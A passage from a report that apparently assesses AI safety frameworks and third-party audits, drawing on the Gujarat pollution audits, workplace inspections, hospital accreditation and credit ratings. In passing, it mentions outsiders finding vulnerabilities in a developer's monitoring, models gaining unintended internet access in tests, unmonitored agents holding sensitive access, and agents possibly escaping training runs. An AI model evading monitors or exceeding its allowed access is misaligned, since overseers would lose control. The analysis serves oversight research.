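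The improvements may also work less well against a new kind of incident than against a repeat of the last one. OpenAI tuned its searches with hindsight. When it published its report, it was still building the tools to end an evaluation automatically if nobody answers an alarm. METR and Redwood found new vulnerabilities when they attacked OpenAI's monitoring in the autumn.

Still, the incident led to promises that an auditor can test, for example by triggering a realistic alarm at night, without warning, and timing how long staff take to pause the work. If staff responded in time to all 30 of 30 such alarms, the true failure rate would probably be below 10%, by the rule of three. This modest result would cover only behaviour that the monitors recognise, but nobody could have reported it about OpenAI in June.

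## Studies of safety frameworks: whether adherence can be measured and tied to lower risk

An auditor can check whether OpenAI keeps the promises it made after the Hugging Face breach. An insurer might want to charge less to developers who keep such promises, but this is worth doing only if those developers also have fewer or smaller disasters.

The quality of a framework's text, a company's adherence to it, and the risk that remains are easily confused. A company that promises only to "consider" security before each release can adhere perfectly while keeping its model weights on an unprotected server. An auditor would have to report a failure at a company that promised to keep out foreign intelligence services and fell slightly short, even though that company is probably much safer.

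*Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) treats a safety framework as a way of measuring risk. Nobody can observe catastrophic risk directly, so under the first version of its policy, Anthropic inferred it from test scores, attempts to break the safeguards and how people would use the model. Anthropic then assigned the model an AI Safety Level (ASL), which determined the safeguards it needed. This measurement is unreliable if two careful evaluators would assign different levels to the same model, and invalid if the levels don't track the risk. Kasirzadeh doubted the measurement for several reasons, including that the numerical cutoffs lacked a rigorous justification and that there was no accountability for assigning too low a level. A developer can put a dangerous model in too low a level and still adhere to its framework by applying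 every safeguard for that level.

An audit of adherence to a safety framework may also address losses of a different size from those an insurer covers. In the February 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), "catastrophic risk" means something like an existential threat or the destabilization of global systems. Anthropic uses separate documents to address the much lower thresholds in laws such as SB 53. An insurer whose cover starts at $1 billion would need those documents audited as well.

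### Scores for texts and scores for conduct

Safety frameworks are easier to score than what companies do, because anyone can read them. In 2025 the nonprofit SaferAI scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria, taken largely from risk management in other dangerous industries, and the scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that had copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52%. These scores are decent evidence of what the documents leave out, but a company may do more or less than it writes down.

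The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, asks panels of experts to grade companies on their conduct as well as their documents, using public material and the companies' answers to a questionnaire. No company got more than a C+ overall in 2025, and none got more than a D for its plans to prevent an existential catastrophe. The grades combine so many factors that an insurer could not tell whether a company got a C+ because it followed its policy poorly, had a weak policy or was reluctant to answer the questionnaire.

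The closest thing to a study of adherence is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang et al., 2025), which used public disclosures to score 16 companies on eight commitments from 2023 and 2024. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. On protecting model weights, the average was 17%, and eleven companies scored zero.

A zero there means the company disclosed nothing that earned a point. A company with excellent security that it doesn't discuss would score the same as one with no security. Weight security is one of the things an insurer most needs to know about, but companies also have the best excuse for not disclosing it.

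Scoring developers from public material also penalises candour, because a developer that had the same failures but disclosed fewer of them would score better. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, discusses the failures that Anthropic disclosed in August 2026, including training a model directly on misaligned behaviour and leaving unrestricted agents unmonitored with access to sensitive resources. He adds that in the misconfigured tests behind Anthropic's three breaches, its models had unintended internet access 141,006 times, and that Anthropic noticed only when events at OpenAI prompted it to review its records. Mowshowitz thought slightly better of the company after reading the report, because he had expected mistakes at least as bad and had not expected it to publish them all.

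### Reviews from inside

Checking adherence properly requires access to a developer's records. In 2025, Aidan Homewood and his co-authors proposed third-party compliance reviews, in which an outsider examines whether a developer is following its own framework, and described minimal and more ambitious ways to run them. Brundage and colleagues, who include Homewood, want auditors to assess developers against regulations and industry best practice as well, because a company that promises only to "consider" security would pass a review based on its own policy alone. They also want a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" that can withdraw accreditation, and standard terms of engagement so that companies can't shop around for a lenient reviewer.

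In their published reviews, METR and SecureBio assessed whether Anthropic's arguments about risk were sound. They did not set out to check, rule by rule, whether staff had followed the policy. The policy provides for outside review of Anthropic's risk reports in some circumstances, but when the company announced the February version of the policy, it said its models did not yet require outside review. According to Mowshowitz, the trust that oversees Anthropic could have requested a review of the August report but had not done so. METR later reviewed parts of that report.

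### Complying by changing the rule

A developer can improve its adherence to a safety framework by changing either its conduct or the framework. In 2023, Anthropic promised to define ASL-4 by the time its models reached ASL-3. It released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, and Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that the policy then in force did not contain the definition as promised. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy outdated and pointed to an October 2024 revision. The company also said the new policy set capability thresholds for ASL-4, though the 2023 promise had also covered detailed tests for warning signs. An auditor applying the policy in force in May 2025 would have passed Anthropic, but would have failed it under the 2023 version.

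The larger change came in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the original policy committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry, and does not commit Anthropic to following the recommendations unilaterally.

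Anthropic (2026) gives three reasons. First, its capability levels were much more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results didn't establish that the risk was high. Longer laboratory studies didn't settle the matter, partly because stronger models were available by the time they finished. Second, governments had been slow to act. Third, some of the safeguards for higher levels might be impossible for one company to implement alone. A RAND report that Anthropic cites says that security against the most capable state attackers is "currently not possible".

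These rest on the argument that if the careful developers pause and the others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive made the same point to TIME. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal essay defending the change, adds that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones.

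The argument about competition is serious. If it is right, keeping the old pledge could have made the world more dangerous, and better adherence would have gone with higher risk. But Anthropic acknowledged that the situation it feared had not yet arisen, so it gave up the pledge before keeping it had required any sacrifice. It also said that it could have kept the old structure by defining the higher levels so that compliance was easy, but rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy. Anthropic deserves credit for that, because the easy definitions would have improved its results in an audit of adherence.

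Auditors can partly guard against policy changes by choosing in advance which version they will measure against. Suppose a policy contains 40 commitments in January, staff break four of them during the year, and the company deletes three of those four before a December audit. Adherence is 97% (36 out of 37) against the December text but 90% (36 out of 40) against the January text. The auditor could report both figures and list every change, noting whether it made the policy stricter or looser. The changelog in the April 2026 edition of Anthropic's policy shows six versions since September 2023, or about one every six months, so an annual audit would usually span more than one version.

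### The dispute over "dramatic acceleration"

A developer's duties often depend on whether a model has crossed a threshold. If an auditor cannot tell whether it has, they cannot determine which rules apply. This problem arose with Anthropic's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, which has changed at least twice since early 2025.

| Version | What would cross the threshold |
|---|---|
| March 2025 | A model that could do the whole job of an entry-level Anthropic researcher, or that would speed up scaling too much |
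| February 2026 | A model that could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one |
| In force by November 2026 | A model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost; or a doubling in the pace of progress, observed or expected, with AI plausibly responsible for a substantial part and further acceleration likely |

The first row comes from NBC DFW's *Anthropic announces updates on security safeguards for its AI models* and the last from Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026). The contents page of Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* lists an updated threshold among the changes since the previous report.

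The choice of baseline can determine whether progress crosses a threshold. The February version compares the present with 2018–2024, while one of the newer version's baselines is the fastest extended progress that Anthropic has seen without significant help from AI. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a benchmark index rose by 10 points a year in 2018–2024 and by 16 in the fastest period, and that it now rises by 30. The pace has tripled relative to 2018–2024 but not quite doubled relative to the fastest period, so it would cross the February version's threshold but not the newer one. The newer baseline may well be the better test of whether AI is causing the speedup.

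In its August report, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had crossed the threshold. Zinner reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private version of the report, and that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking Anthropic had not yet crossed the threshold. METR's Ajeya Cotra, whom Mowshowitz quotes, read her colleagues' evidence and Anthropic's policy in November and thought it had. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI*, reports a lower estimate from the philosopher Toby Ord, who argues that one model, Mythos, came from a much bigger training run, which usually brings a one-off jump, and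 that progress without this jump was only about 1.4 times as fast.

Nobody can measure the pace of research well enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2. The uncertainty in METR's estimate for October was many times wider than that gap. An auditor could reasonably have reported that Anthropic was below the threshold in July, or that it was above it, and the company's duties would have depended on the answer.

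Anthropic then settled the question itself, in the documents for its stock market listing. Zinner compared three versions of the same passage:

- On 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until afterwards.
- On 2 November, it added that this had already happened in the past, and that it might "imminently meet" the threshold.
- On 10 November, it said that it had met the threshold, on the basis of its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models.

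The day before the last filing, Anthropic's safety report on its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, said that the company did not consider the model to have met the threshold, though it was uncertain. Both statements can be true, because the policy lets the company count acceleration that it expects. This is reasonable because by the time benchmark scores show faster progress, the research behind it is finished, and safeguards triggered by the scores will be late.

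A rule about expectations is hard to audit. METR could examine the July figures, but Anthropic's forecasts for future models were among the material that METR could not publish. Zinner found no announcement of the decision outside the filing. A company has strong legal reasons to tell investors about risks before it sells them shares, which may explain why the decision appeared first in the filing.

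Reaching the threshold is not a breach, but it matters because Anthropic said it would then take further steps. These include logging all critical AI development and searching the logs for misconduct by people and models, completing ambitious security projects, and making its own testers better at finding jailbreaks than the outsiders in its bug-bounty programs. An auditor could check the last of these by giving both groups the same model for the same period and counting what each finds, but it would be much harder to check whether the security projects were ambitious. When it filed, Anthropic had said only that it was evaluating the implications.

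Mowshowitz no longer takes such thresholds literally. If a model crosses one in a way that seems harmless, he expects the developer to change the threshold or find a way around it. If a model is obviously dangerous but still below the threshold, he expects the developer to act as though it had crossed. If he is right, the developer's judgement matters more than the thresholds, and an adherence score would leave out much of what determines the risk.

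### How long a study would take

Suppose that an auditor could measure adherence perfectly, and that it halved each developer's annual chance of causing a catastrophe, from 1% to 0.5%. To show this, researchers would compare a group of developers who adhere with a group who don't. By the usual standard, the study should have an 80% chance of detecting the difference (its power) and only a 5% chance of reporting one that isn't there. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two annual rates, each group needs about

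*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

developer-years. The 1.96 comes from the limit on false alarms and the 0.84 from the required power. With rates of 1% and 0.5%, this gives 7.84 × 0.014875 / 0.000025, or about 4,700 developer-years in each group. Ten developers would take over 900 years to supply them. The researchers would also have to record about 70 catastrophes, 47 in one group and 23 in the other.

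| Annual rate without adherence | Annual rate with adherence | Developer-years per group | Years with ten developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 430 | 86 |
| 1% | 0.1% | 1,100 | 210 |
| 1% | 0.5% | 4,700 | 930 |
| 0.1% | 0.05% | 47,000 | 9,400 |

Even if adherence prevented nine in ten catastrophes, the study would take two centuries. If catastrophes are common enough for the first row to apply, running a study would be the wrong response.

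A shorter study would probably observe no catastrophes. If ten developers took part for five years and half of them adhered to their frameworks, the chance of no catastrophe in either group would be about 69%. That result would be almost as likely if adherence made no difference, so it would be only weak evidence that the frameworks work.

The formula is also optimistic, because it treats every developer-year as an independent trial of the same risk. Developers copy one another's methods and hire one another's staff, and their models in 2030 may have little in common with those of 2026. A single catastrophe would also change how every developer behaves and how governments regulate them, so data from before and after it would not be comparable.

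### Capability as a confounder

Even a very large sample would not be enough, because developers do not adopt frameworks at random. The companies with the most capable models, which can do the most damage, have also had the most reason to write full frameworks and hire people to carry them out. In the following invented example, adherence halves the risk for every kind of developer, but leading developers adhere four times as often as trailing ones.

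| | Catastrophes among those who adhere | Catastrophes among those who don't |
|---|---|---|
| Leading developers | 8 in 800 developer-years (1%) | 4 in 200 (2%) |
| Trailing developers | 0.2 in 200 (0.1%) | 1.6 in 800 (0.2%) |
| All developers | 8.2 in 1,000 (0.82%) | 5.6 in 1,000 (0.56%) |

An insurer who saw only the bottom row would conclude that adherence makes catastrophes almost one and a half times as likely, and might charge adherent developers more. Comparing leading developers only with one another would remove the error, but it would shrink the sample and require a good measure of capability. Benchmarks provide a rough measure at best, as METR's three answers for GPT-5.6 Sol showed.

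The if-then structure of frameworks adds to the problem. A developer whose models are too weak to reach any threshold has few duties, so it can have a perfect adherence record while doing almost nothing.

Other confounders work in the opposite direction. A company with careful managers will probably follow its framework and also take many precautions that the framework doesn't mention. Adherence would then be correlated with lower risk without causing much of it, and a law that forced careless companies to adhere would reduce risk less than lawmakers expected. Incidents can also lead companies to improve their frameworks, as the breach of Hugging Face led OpenAI to write stricter escalation rules. A researcher who compared the rules at the end of 2026 with that year's incidents could therefore find that strict rules were correlated with bad incidents.

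### Reasons to expect a link

None of this shows that frameworks fail to reduce risk. A framework can force a company to run tests it would otherwise skip in the rush before a release. It can name a person who has to sign the decision, as Anthropic's does with its responsible scaling officer, and whose career could suffer if the decision is a bad one. It also creates the records needed to reconstruct what went wrong. All of these could lower the share of attempts that get past the safeguards, though they would do little about attackers or victims.

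Anthropic cites its own history as evidence that its policy works as a "forcing function." It says the need to comply with ASL-3 led it to build increasingly accurate classifiers, which block dangerous requests and answers about chemical and biological weapons. It activated the ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025. Some competitors have since adopted similar classifiers, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind published their own frameworks within months of Anthropic's first.

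This is Anthropic's account of its own success, and it doesn't show what the company would have built without a policy. But events happened in the order we would expect if the policy had an effect, and outsiders could check that order. If internal records show that engineers began work on the classifiers because a threshold was approaching, or that the company delayed a launch until the classifiers were ready, the policy probably made a difference. Researchers could count such cases across companies. A framework that has never delayed or changed a release may have had no influence, even if staff faithfully completed the paperwork.

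The classifiers also show how a safeguard can lapse under a policy that requires it. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes an eleven-month gap in the classifiers that Anthropic had not noticed. The gap led the company to take a less favourable view of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons. During those months, an auditor could have correctly confirmed that the company had classifiers, as its framework promised, and still missed the gap.

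### Outcomes that researchers could study now

Security breaches, time to detection and safeguard failures per test can all be measured within a few years, because the events involved are common enough. If developers who don't adhere each had ten security incidents a year and those who do had five, the formula would require only about five developer-years in each group (taking each rate as its own variance, as is usual for counts). Ten developers could supply those in a single year. Incidents come in clusters, so a real study would have to run longer, though not for centuries.

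Tests of safeguards are faster still. Showing that one safeguard fails on 0.5% of attacks and another on 1% takes about 4,700 attacks on each. The calculation is the same as for catastrophes, but a computer might run the attacks in an afternoon. The test would establish very precisely which safeguard is better, but not whether adherence made the difference, because the comparison between developers still rests on ten companies, however many attacks each of them faces. If five adhere and five don't, and adherence is irrelevant, the five who adhere will rank in the top five by chance about once in 252 tries. That ranking would be persuasive, but one that mixed the two groups probably would not be, and capability would confound the comparison as before.

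Comparisons within a company avoid some of this. Researchers could run the same attacks on the same model with and without a safeguard that the company's framework requires. The difference in results would show the safeguard's effect on those attacks, with capability held constant. Repeating the test each quarter would have given Anthropic several chances to find its gap within eleven months.

Time to detection, the interval between the start of a failure and its discovery, can get worse as monitoring improves. A company that begins to search its old logs will find failures that have been running for months, which raises its average, while a company that never looks will have nothing to report. Researchers can solve this problem by planting faults, because they know when each one started. They could switch off a filter in a copy of the system, or add a record of a forbidden transfer to the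 logs, on randomly chosen dates. If they did this before and after a new rule took effect, with the dates and measures fixed beforehand so that nobody could change them, they would learn whether the rule had made staff quicker to notice failures.

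## Evidence from other industries: whether passing an audit predicts fewer severe losses

Ten AI developers are too few for a study of rare disasters. But regulators have inspected thousands of factories, workplaces and hospitals over several decades. Researchers can use those records to check whether auditors' reports were accurate and whether inspected sites had fewer losses afterwards. The best evidence comes from studies of sites chosen for inspection by lottery, because careful and careless managers then had the same chance of being inspected.

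### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required highly polluting factories to hire private auditors, who measure their emissions three times a year. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, though audit teams had to renew their certification every two years and the regulator could strike off anyone who filed false reports. *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that factories paid about 24,000 rupees on average, while a proper audit of a typical textile factory cost around 40,000. At those prices, many auditors were probably skipping some of the measurements.

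The researchers had engineering colleges repeat the measurements on unannounced visits. For particulates (soot and dust), the auditors had reported 93% of factories as within the legal limit, but 59% of the colleges' readings were over it. Emissions vary from day to day, which explains some of the disagreement. But the auditors had reported 73% of factories in a narrow band just below the limit, where the colleges found only 19%.

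Even if every factory that the auditors failed was over the limit, they caught only 7 of every 59 violators, or 12%. A pass should therefore have lowered an insurer's estimate of the chance that a factory was over the limit from 59% to 56% at best.

For about half of the 473 factories in the experiment, the researchers changed the system in four ways:

- A lottery assigned the auditor, whom the factory could not refuse.
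- A central fund paid a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees.
- The colleges rechecked a random 20% of readings.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

The table covers all the pollutants. The last row is calculated from the other two and assumes that auditors never failed a reading that was within the limit.

| | Old system | Reformed system |
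|---|---|---|
| Readings over the limit, according to the colleges | 44.3% | 38.5% |
| Readings over the limit, according to the auditors | 15.5% | 33.1% |
| Passing readings that were really over the limit, at best | 34% | 8% |

Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the reformed one, so the improvement came from the incentives rather than from hiring more honest people. Because the experiment tested the four changes together, it can't show how much each contributed, although reported pollution jumped when pay for accuracy began.

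The factories' average pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations, almost entirely because the dirtiest factories cleaned up. They had the most to fear from an honest report. When the regulator found a reading more than ten times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off the power over 70% of the time, compared with less than 10% for readings up to one and a half times the limit. If the regulator hadn't punished bad results, truthful audits might have changed very little.

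More frequent visits achieved less than better incentives. In a related experiment, the researchers doubled the state's own inspection rate for some factories and chose the extra visits at random. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports that these factories complied only slightly more. When inspectors chose where to go, they visited half of the factories less than once a year and those they expected to pollute most up to ten times. Duflo and colleagues estimate that visits chosen this way reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. An insurer that demands more AI audits on a fixed schedule may therefore get less for its money than one that lets auditors go where they suspect problems.

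### Random inspections and injuries

Workplace injuries, unlike pollution readings, are actual losses. California's workplace safety regulator used to choose some employers in dangerous industries at random for inspection. In *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012) compared 409 of these employers with 409 similar ones. Injuries fell by 9.4% relative to the comparison group (95% interval 2.1% to 17.7%), and the cost of injuries fell by 26% (8% to 51%). In congressional testimony with the same title, Levine (2012) said the decline lasted at least five years.

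This was not quite a randomised trial, because the researchers could see who had won the lottery but not who had entered and lost, so they had to build their own comparison group. A US Department of Labor review rates the evidence as moderate for this reason.

The researchers counted injuries using workers' compensation claims rather than employers' own injury logs, because inspections don't change employers' incentives to record claims. Inspectors often find the logs incomplete and order employers to improve them, which raises the number of recorded injuries. After the regulator fined a few large manufacturing plants millions of dollars for poor records in the late 1980s, the injury rates reported by very large plants more than doubled. Studies of whether audits reduce AI incidents will need a similar source outside the developers' own logs.

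A larger study, Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, covers 13,251 of the most hazardous American workplaces, some of which the federal regulator selected for inspection by lottery. The selected workplaces had 3% fewer injuries serious enough to cause time off work. If inspections had no effect, a difference at least that large would still turn up about 7% of the time, so the result is suggestive but not strong. The 3% figure probably understates the effect of an inspection, because a fifth of the selected workplaces were never inspected and about a quarter of the others were inspected later. *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) examines a federal program that assigned some inspections at random, and estimates that each inspection reduced serious injuries by 9% over five years.

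Inspections therefore probably make workplaces somewhat safer. But these studies compared inspected workplaces with uninspected ones, not workplaces that passed with workplaces that failed. An insurer could use them to justify paying for inspections, but not lowering premiums for workplaces that get good reports.

The losses were also small. Employers in the California study had average workers' compensation costs of $25,253 a year, and California's threshold for an AI catastrophe is about 40,000 times that. Costs fell by a larger percentage than injuries did, so the average injury cost about 18% less. Inspections may therefore have prevented some of the worse injuries, but the confidence intervals are too wide to be sure.

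### Accredited hospitals

Studies of hospitals come closer to testing whether a pass predicts fewer deaths, but the passes were not randomly assigned. *Association between patient outcomes and accreditation in US hospitals* (Lam, Figueroa and colleagues, 2018) covers 4.2 million admissions of patients aged 65 or over at 4,400 hospitals. Independent organisations had accredited about three quarters of the hospitals, and state agencies inspected the rest.

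Among patients with 15 common medical conditions, 10.2% died within 30 days at accredited hospitals and 10.6% at unaccredited ones, after adjustment for differences between patients and hospitals. For six kinds of surgery, the rate was 2.4% in both groups. Lam and colleagues conclude that accreditation is not associated with lower mortality, because the difference for medical conditions missed the strict significance threshold they had set in advance to allow for testing several outcomes. Their data don't support so strong a conclusion. A difference of 0.4 percentage points is one death in every 250 patients (95% confidence interval one in 1,000 to one in 125), which would matter a great deal if accreditation caused it.

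The study also compared two kinds of inspection and included no uninspected hospitals, so if both kinds prevent deaths, it would show only the difference between them. State agencies visit every year without warning, whereas the Joint Commission, the largest accreditor, visits every 18 to 36 months. Hospitals pay their accreditors, who also advise them on how to prepare for inspections. Patients did no better at hospitals accredited by the Joint Commission than at those accredited by its competitors.

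According to Lam and colleagues, inspectors still look mainly at whether a hospital has the right people, equipment and procedures, and less at what happens to its patients. In the terms used for AI audits, accreditation mostly supports the claim that staff follow the process. Pellegrini (2019), in *Study on value of accreditation falls flat on methodology, patient focus*, objects that researchers should judge accreditation by the outcomes it is designed to improve. He cites a count of 170 studies of accreditation or certification, of which 135 were favourable and 4 negative. His objection is fair if the question is whether accreditors do their job, but it doesn't help a patient who wants to know which hospital would give her the lowest risk of dying.

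Fewer studies have looked at patients' outcomes. *The impact of hospital accreditation on the quality of healthcare*, a systematic review, found 24, of which 15 reported a benefit, 5 reported no benefit, and none reported overall harm. Researchers may be less likely to publish disappointing results, so the count probably overstates the benefit of accreditation. The study designs also vary in quality. In South Korea, *Association between Accreditation and In-Hospital Mortality in Patients with Major Cardiovascular Diseases* reports that fewer heart-attack and stroke patients died after their hospitals gained accreditation than before. A before-and-after comparison cannot rule out that treatment improved everywhere over the same period.

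Comparisons between hospitals can also make accreditation look less effective than it is. *Hospitals accreditation status in Indonesia* found slightly higher mortality at accredited hospitals, which are mostly large referral centres that receive the sickest patients.

The most useful result for an insurer may come from Denmark. *Comparison of Major Clinical Outcomes between Accredited and Nonaccredited Hospitals* reports that patients at hospitals that complied highly with accreditation standards were less likely to die within 30 days than patients at hospitals with low compliance. The standards may not have caused the difference, since well-run hospitals may both comply more fully and save more lives. But the result suggests that an insurer should ask for an auditor's detailed scores, because a pass alone doesn't distinguish a hospital that met every standard from one that barely passed.

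### Certificates that companies choose to seek

When certification is voluntary, certified companies may have fewer losses even if certification does nothing. The American workplace safety regulator runs the Voluntary Protection Programs, a scheme whose members have injury rates far below their industries' averages. Levine points out that a low rate is a condition of joining and staying in. Suppose 100 average employers adopt the scheme's methods and the methods are useless. Two years later, some will have fewer injuries by luck, and only those can join. Members will then have low and falling injury rates, so the scheme will appear to work.

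Britain's Cyber Essentials scheme certifies that an organisation has basic protections against common attacks, such as firewalls and prompt software updates. A cyber insurer can compare the claims of certified and uncertified customers, but careful companies are more likely to apply, so any difference may not be due to certification.

Suppose an insurer has 1,000 customers, and the certificate has no effect on any of them. The 300 careful ones each have a 2% chance of a claim per year, and the 700 careless ones have a 6% chance. If 80% of the careful and 20% of the careless get certified, the certified group has a claim rate of 3.5% and the uncertified group 5.6%. A useless certificate would then go with 38% fewer claims. (The numbers are invented.)

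The insurer can still use this difference to set premiums, because the certificate helps it identify careful customers. But if it makes the certificate compulsory, careless customers get certified too, and the claim rate among certified customers rises to 4.8%. The insurer then loses money if it set its premiums for 3.5%. AI audits could become less informative in the same way. A developer that invites auditors in now may well be more careful than average, but a pass will be weaker evidence of that once Illinois requires audits in 2028.

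Even if a certificate did reduce insurance claims, we would still need to know which kinds of claims it reduced. Basic protections should stop a criminal who tries the same trick on thousands of companies, but they would do much less against an intelligence service that wants one particular set of model weights.

### Good marks before severe losses

Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks bundled mortgages and other loans into securities and paid credit rating agencies to grade them. The agencies gave many of these securities their top grade, AAA. In *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, independent policy analyst Keller Scholl argues that the agencies had every reason to be lenient, because a bank that disliked a grade could take its business to a competitor. He adds that the penalties came about a decade later and were never large enough to threaten an agency's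 survival.

Duflo and colleagues cite two studies that support part of this account. The first found that, in one agency, the team that monitored existing ratings judged bundled debt more accurately than the team that dealt with clients, and that the gap in accuracy between the teams predicted later downgrades. The second found that an agency paid by the companies it rated and an agency paid by investors differed more in their ratings of the same company when the company-paid agency probably had more business at stake.

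But honest raters could also have been badly wrong, because losses on a bundle depend on whether the loans fail together. Suppose a bundle contains 100 loans, each with a 5% chance of default, and the safest investors lose money only if more than 20 default. If defaults are independent, the chance that these investors lose money is about one in 50 million. Now suppose that house prices collapse in one year out of ten, and that each loan has a 32% chance of default in that year and a 2% chance in the others. The average is still 5%, but the safest investors lose money about once a decade. A rater could check every borrower's income correctly and still miss this risk, because it comes from the loans' shared dependence on house prices. An insurer that covers several AI developers faces the same kind of risk if their safeguards are similar enough for one attack to defeat them all.

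In March 2005, workers restarting a unit at BP's oil refinery in Texas City overfilled a tower. Flammable liquid escaped through a vent stack and exploded, killing 15 people. An independent panel led by James Baker, a former US secretary of state, later found that BP had treated its low rate of personal injuries as a sign that process safety (the prevention of fires, explosions and leaks) was also good.

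The injury rate was not an audit, but an auditor could have made the same mistake. The rate mostly measures accidents such as falls and cuts, which can become rarer without anyone checking the level gauge on a tower. These accidents shared almost none of the explosion's causal path, so they were poor precursors of it. If an AI developer reports that its models give customers fewer harmful answers, that is likewise very little evidence about whether an agent could escape from a training run.

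The Center for Progressive Reform's *Updating OSHA Inspection Policies* warns that if inspectors go only where injury rates are high, they will visit many compliant firms and miss firms that under-report injuries or have dangerous conditions that have not yet seriously hurt anyone.

### Common losses and rare ones

| Setting | What inspectors or managers looked at | Loss | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
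| Gujarat factories | Emissions | Daily pollution | Pollution fell, mostly at the dirtiest factories |
| Californian workplaces | Hazards and compliance with safety rules | Common injuries | 9.4% fewer |
| American workplaces in the federal lottery | The same | Injuries that cause time off work | 3% fewer; could be chance |
| American hospitals | Staff, equipment and procedures | Deaths within 30 days, from about 1 in 40 to 1 in 10 patients | Slightly fewer or no difference |
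| Bundled loans | Credit risk of each bundle | Many loans failing together | Top grades preceded very large losses |
| Texas City refinery | Personal injuries | Explosion | Good figures preceded 15 deaths |

All the benefits appear in the first four rows, where losses are common enough to study. If inspections also prevented one refinery explosion in ten, none of these studies would have detected the effect. People also remember the cases in the last two rows because they ended badly. Independent panels don't investigate refineries that have good safety figures and never explode, so the two disasters show that good marks can precede a severe loss, but not how often they do.

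None of these studies shows that audit grades predicted rare, severe losses. The comparison of ratings teams comes closest, because the more accurate team had identified problems with some securities before the agency downgraded them. But a downgrade is a change of opinion rather than a loss, and researchers made the comparison with hindsight. Nuclear power is a natural place to look for better evidence, because operators grade one another's plants in detail. But severe accidents are so rare that researchers would have to compare the grades with precursors such as unplanned shutdowns.

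In Gujarat, the worst polluters improved most, which is one reason for optimism. But a heavily polluting factory produces extreme readings every day, which an honest auditor with the right instrument will find, while a company heading for a catastrophe may produce normal readings until it happens.

### Scholl's objection to private AI auditors

Scholl uses the example of the rating agencies to argue against a plan from Andrew Freedman, who runs the nonprofit Fathom. Under the plan, governments would set safety standards for AI and license private organisations to verify that developers meet them. Developers that opt in and get certified would have some protection from liability. Scholl expects the verifiers to do the minimum that the government requires and compete on speed and cost, since a strict verifier would lose its customers. He doubts that threats such as withdrawing a licence would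 prevent this. Prager Metis, the accounting firm that audited the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX, paid a fine of only $745,000.

He also thinks customers won't correct the problem. Someone who buys a building wants it to meet a strict fire code because she would be inside if it burned. But some buyers of AI might prefer a lenient verifier, since most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on other people.

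The Gujarat experiment is the best reply to Scholl, because it began with almost exactly the market he fears and made the reports much more truthful within two years. Scholl mentions random assignment, which people proposed for the rating agencies, but objects that it would remove the competition meant to make verifiers invent better tests. In Gujarat, auditors could not compete for clients but still had a financial reason to do good work, because the fund paid more for accuracy.

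Scholl's objection still holds in a narrower form. The fund rewarded auditors for matching a measurement that engineering colleges already knew how to make. AI auditors need new tests, so governments or donors would probably have to pay separately for the research to develop them.

Rechecks would work well for the parts of an AI audit that have a definite answer, such as whether each transfer of model weights had two approvals. If a second team independently rechecked each finding with a probability of 20%, it would have an 89% chance of rechecking at least one of ten falsified findings. But if two teams with the same tools both missed a model's hidden tendency, their reports would agree and the fund would pay both a bonus. Reforms like Gujarat's can make auditors report what they know, but can't help them discover what nobody knows how to measure. A reader commented under Scholl's article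 that the rating agencies could at least read every loan, while an AI auditor can inspect only part of a model.

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes that developers pay into a common fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. The suggested contribution is 0.05% of each company's capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million a year at the time. This would take the choice of auditor away from the developer, as in Gujarat. An insurer should also want the random rechecks and the pay for accuracy, because an assessor paid regardless of quality has little reason to work hard.

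Randomly assigning auditors would be harder in AI because only a handful of organisations can examine a frontier model, whereas Gujarat had dozens of audit firms. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year where auditors need a long time to learn a client's business, as they surely would at an AI company.

### Which results carry over to AI

The studies with good results had several advantages that AI auditors only partly share.

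| Condition | Other industries | AI developers |
|---|---|---|
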